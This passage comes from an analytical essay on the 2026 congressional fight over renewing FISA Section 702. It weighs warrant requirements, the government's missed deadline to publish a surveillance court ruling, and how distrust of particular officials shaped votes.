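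For Locke, people who lose confidence in a government can take back the power they entrusted to it. Here legislators withheld their consent, but the monitoring continued. There are good practical reasons for this, since an abrupt stop could leave the agencies without information in the middle of an investigation. But it also meant that the legislators' refusal offered no protection against Pulte, who served as acting director until the Senate confirmed Clayton on July 28.

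### The fight in December

As of December 5, Congress had not renewed the law. Supporters wanted to renew it before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes also wanted to act quickly, because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

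A coalition of 27 groups objected that attaching the law to the defence bill would prevent a proper vote on reforms. A member who wanted warrants would have to vote against the entire defence bill. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, thought attaching the law to a larger bill was the only way to renew it in 2026. Dick Durbin, his counterpart on the judiciary committee, doubted that even this would work.

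Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that the defence bill was itself in trouble because of disagreements over the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion in proposed spending. On December 3, Senate leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a package that would fund the government beyond December 11 and might include the defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). There was no sign in reports from the first days of December that negotiators had agreed to include Section 702.

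Trump had made agreement harder by demanding that Congress also pass his elections bill, the SAVE America Act, a condition unrelated to whether the monitor is trustworthy. In April he had called for an 18-month renewal, but later in the year he said he opposed FISA without the elections bill.

### Would a warrant rule be dangerous?

Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to congressional leaders that any delay in renewing the law would put American lives at risk. Intelligence officials say a warrant rule would endanger national security by making the programme less effective. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued that it would be a mistake to require a separate warrant for information the government had already collected.

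*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares searching the Section 702 database for an American to an FBI agent checking a suspect's tax returns. The government already holds the returns lawfully, so the agent doesn't need a warrant to read them. The surveillance court has accepted this kind of reasoning several times. In February 2025, however, a federal judge became the first to rule that these searches generally require a warrant. The case, *United States v. Hasbajrami*, is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

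The tax comparison leaves out how the government got the messages. A taxpayer knows that she is giving her return to the state, but the importer in Chicago thinks she is writing only to her supplier. Officials could collect her emails without a warrant because they were interested in someone else. If they later become interested in her, that reason no longer justifies what they are doing. It is hard to see why permission to collect her emails should include permission to access them.

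The practical objection is stronger. An agent checking whether foreign hackers plan to attack an American hospital will have no probable cause to suspect the hospital of anything, so a badly drafted rule could keep him from warning it. Legislators could make exceptions for emergencies and for searches the possible victim has agreed to. The workload is also less of a problem than it was, because the FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from an average of 327 a day in 2022 to about 20 in 2025.

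Requiring warrants does not guarantee that agents will be honest. Locke Step's newsletter article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recalls that the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, contained 17 significant errors and omissions even though they went before a judge. It argues that investigators found the errors only because the FBI had to make sworn applications. That is a good reason to require such applications, but a warrant rule would have done nothing about the filters if agents didn't think they were conducting a search.

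### The missed deadline

The government had until September 13 to publish the March ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. In July Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected to release it before the deadline. The ruling was still secret in early December.

On October 26, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, demanded an explanation. They wrote that if the administration ignored this simple requirement, "it is unclear why Congress or the American people should trust this administration" to obey the other limits on Section 702. *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* quotes the letter.

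The senators' inference is reasonable. Outsiders can't see what an agent types into a database, so when the government breaks a rule in public view, such as the deadline for publishing a ruling, they have less reason to believe that it follows the rules they can't check. The late publication doesn't prove that agents are reading Americans' messages improperly. Officials may have been protecting sources or waiting for the appeal, though neither explains why they didn't publish even a summary. The delay also keeps Congress from openly debating the court's objections while it considers whether to renew the law.

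### How much did distrust of Pulte matter?

The votes in April and June are close to a before-and-after test. The April 30 extension must have had dozens of Democratic votes, since Republicans held only a narrow majority. In June, only seven House Democrats voted for a shorter extension of the same powers. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 147 House Democrats had voted to renew the law for two years, according to a fact sheet by Himes (2026). That was 71% of them, compared with about 3% of those who voted in June 2026.

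Some Democrats who had supported the programme already distrusted the Trump administration in April, before it chose Pulte, and by June it had also refused to release the court's ruling. Some Democrats may have been willing to accept a short extension but refused as a bargaining tactic, to make Trump back down. On the day of the House vote, he announced that he would nominate Clayton.

Many opponents would have voted no whoever was in charge. Lawmakers from both parties have sought a warrant requirement for almost two decades, and Wyden (2026) asked colleagues in April to oppose any renewal without reforms. The extension would have had a majority if 11 of the 19 Republicans who voted no, or 11 of the Democrats who did, had voted yes. Distrust of Pulte probably explains why so many regular Democratic supporters voted no, but their votes denied the extension a majority only because an older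 dispute had already divided the Republicans.

Events after Pulte left support this reading. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes the collapse in Democratic support as temporary, and by November Himes and Warner were pushing for renewal again. Senator Wyden was not, and said in a statement from his office that Clayton couldn't be trusted with the programme either.

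### Persons or rules?

Trust in particular people also explains some of the changes of mind on the other side. In 2024, as a candidate, Trump told Congress to "KILL FISA". As president, he called it extremely important to the military. Tuccille (2026) notes in *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses* that the spies now work for him. Gabbard, who had once tried to repeal Section 702, gave a better reason for changing her mind. She said the law had gained new protections.

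Consent that depends on who holds office can quickly go out of date. The court approved a year of collection in March, and by the end of July three people had led the intelligence agencies. The House's bill of April 29 would have lasted until April 2029, three months into the next presidency. Members who voted for it because they trusted Trump, or expected to trust his successor, couldn't know who the successor would be. The coalition wrote in its letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, that constitutional protections "should not depend on who is president".

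Himes has also called Section 702 the most rigorously overseen intelligence programme in the country. Oversight that good would have made it difficult for a bad director to misuse the programme, so Pulte's appointment should have mattered much less. If Pulte was as dangerous as Himes said, the safeguards depended too much on the people running them, and replacing him with Clayton removed one danger without fixing that weakness.

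Democrats had good reason to refuse while the safeguards were weak, because it matters who is in charge when rules can't restrain them. They had less reason to return to the same terms once Trump had chosen someone else. They could instead have asked which rules would make them willing to leave the programme in Pulte's hands.

Internal approval by FBI lawyers would probably not be enough, because the president can replace the director they work under. A judge who approves searches for Americans is harder to replace, but foreigners would still lack that protection. The law would also have to count the use of filters as a search and require a record of it.

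Congress could respond to the missed deadline by adding a penalty for lateness. The FBI's power to search for Americans would lapse whenever the government failed to publish a ruling or summary on time, and return only once it published. Legislators would not have to trust an administration to meet the deadline, because officials who wanted to keep searching would have their own reason to meet it.
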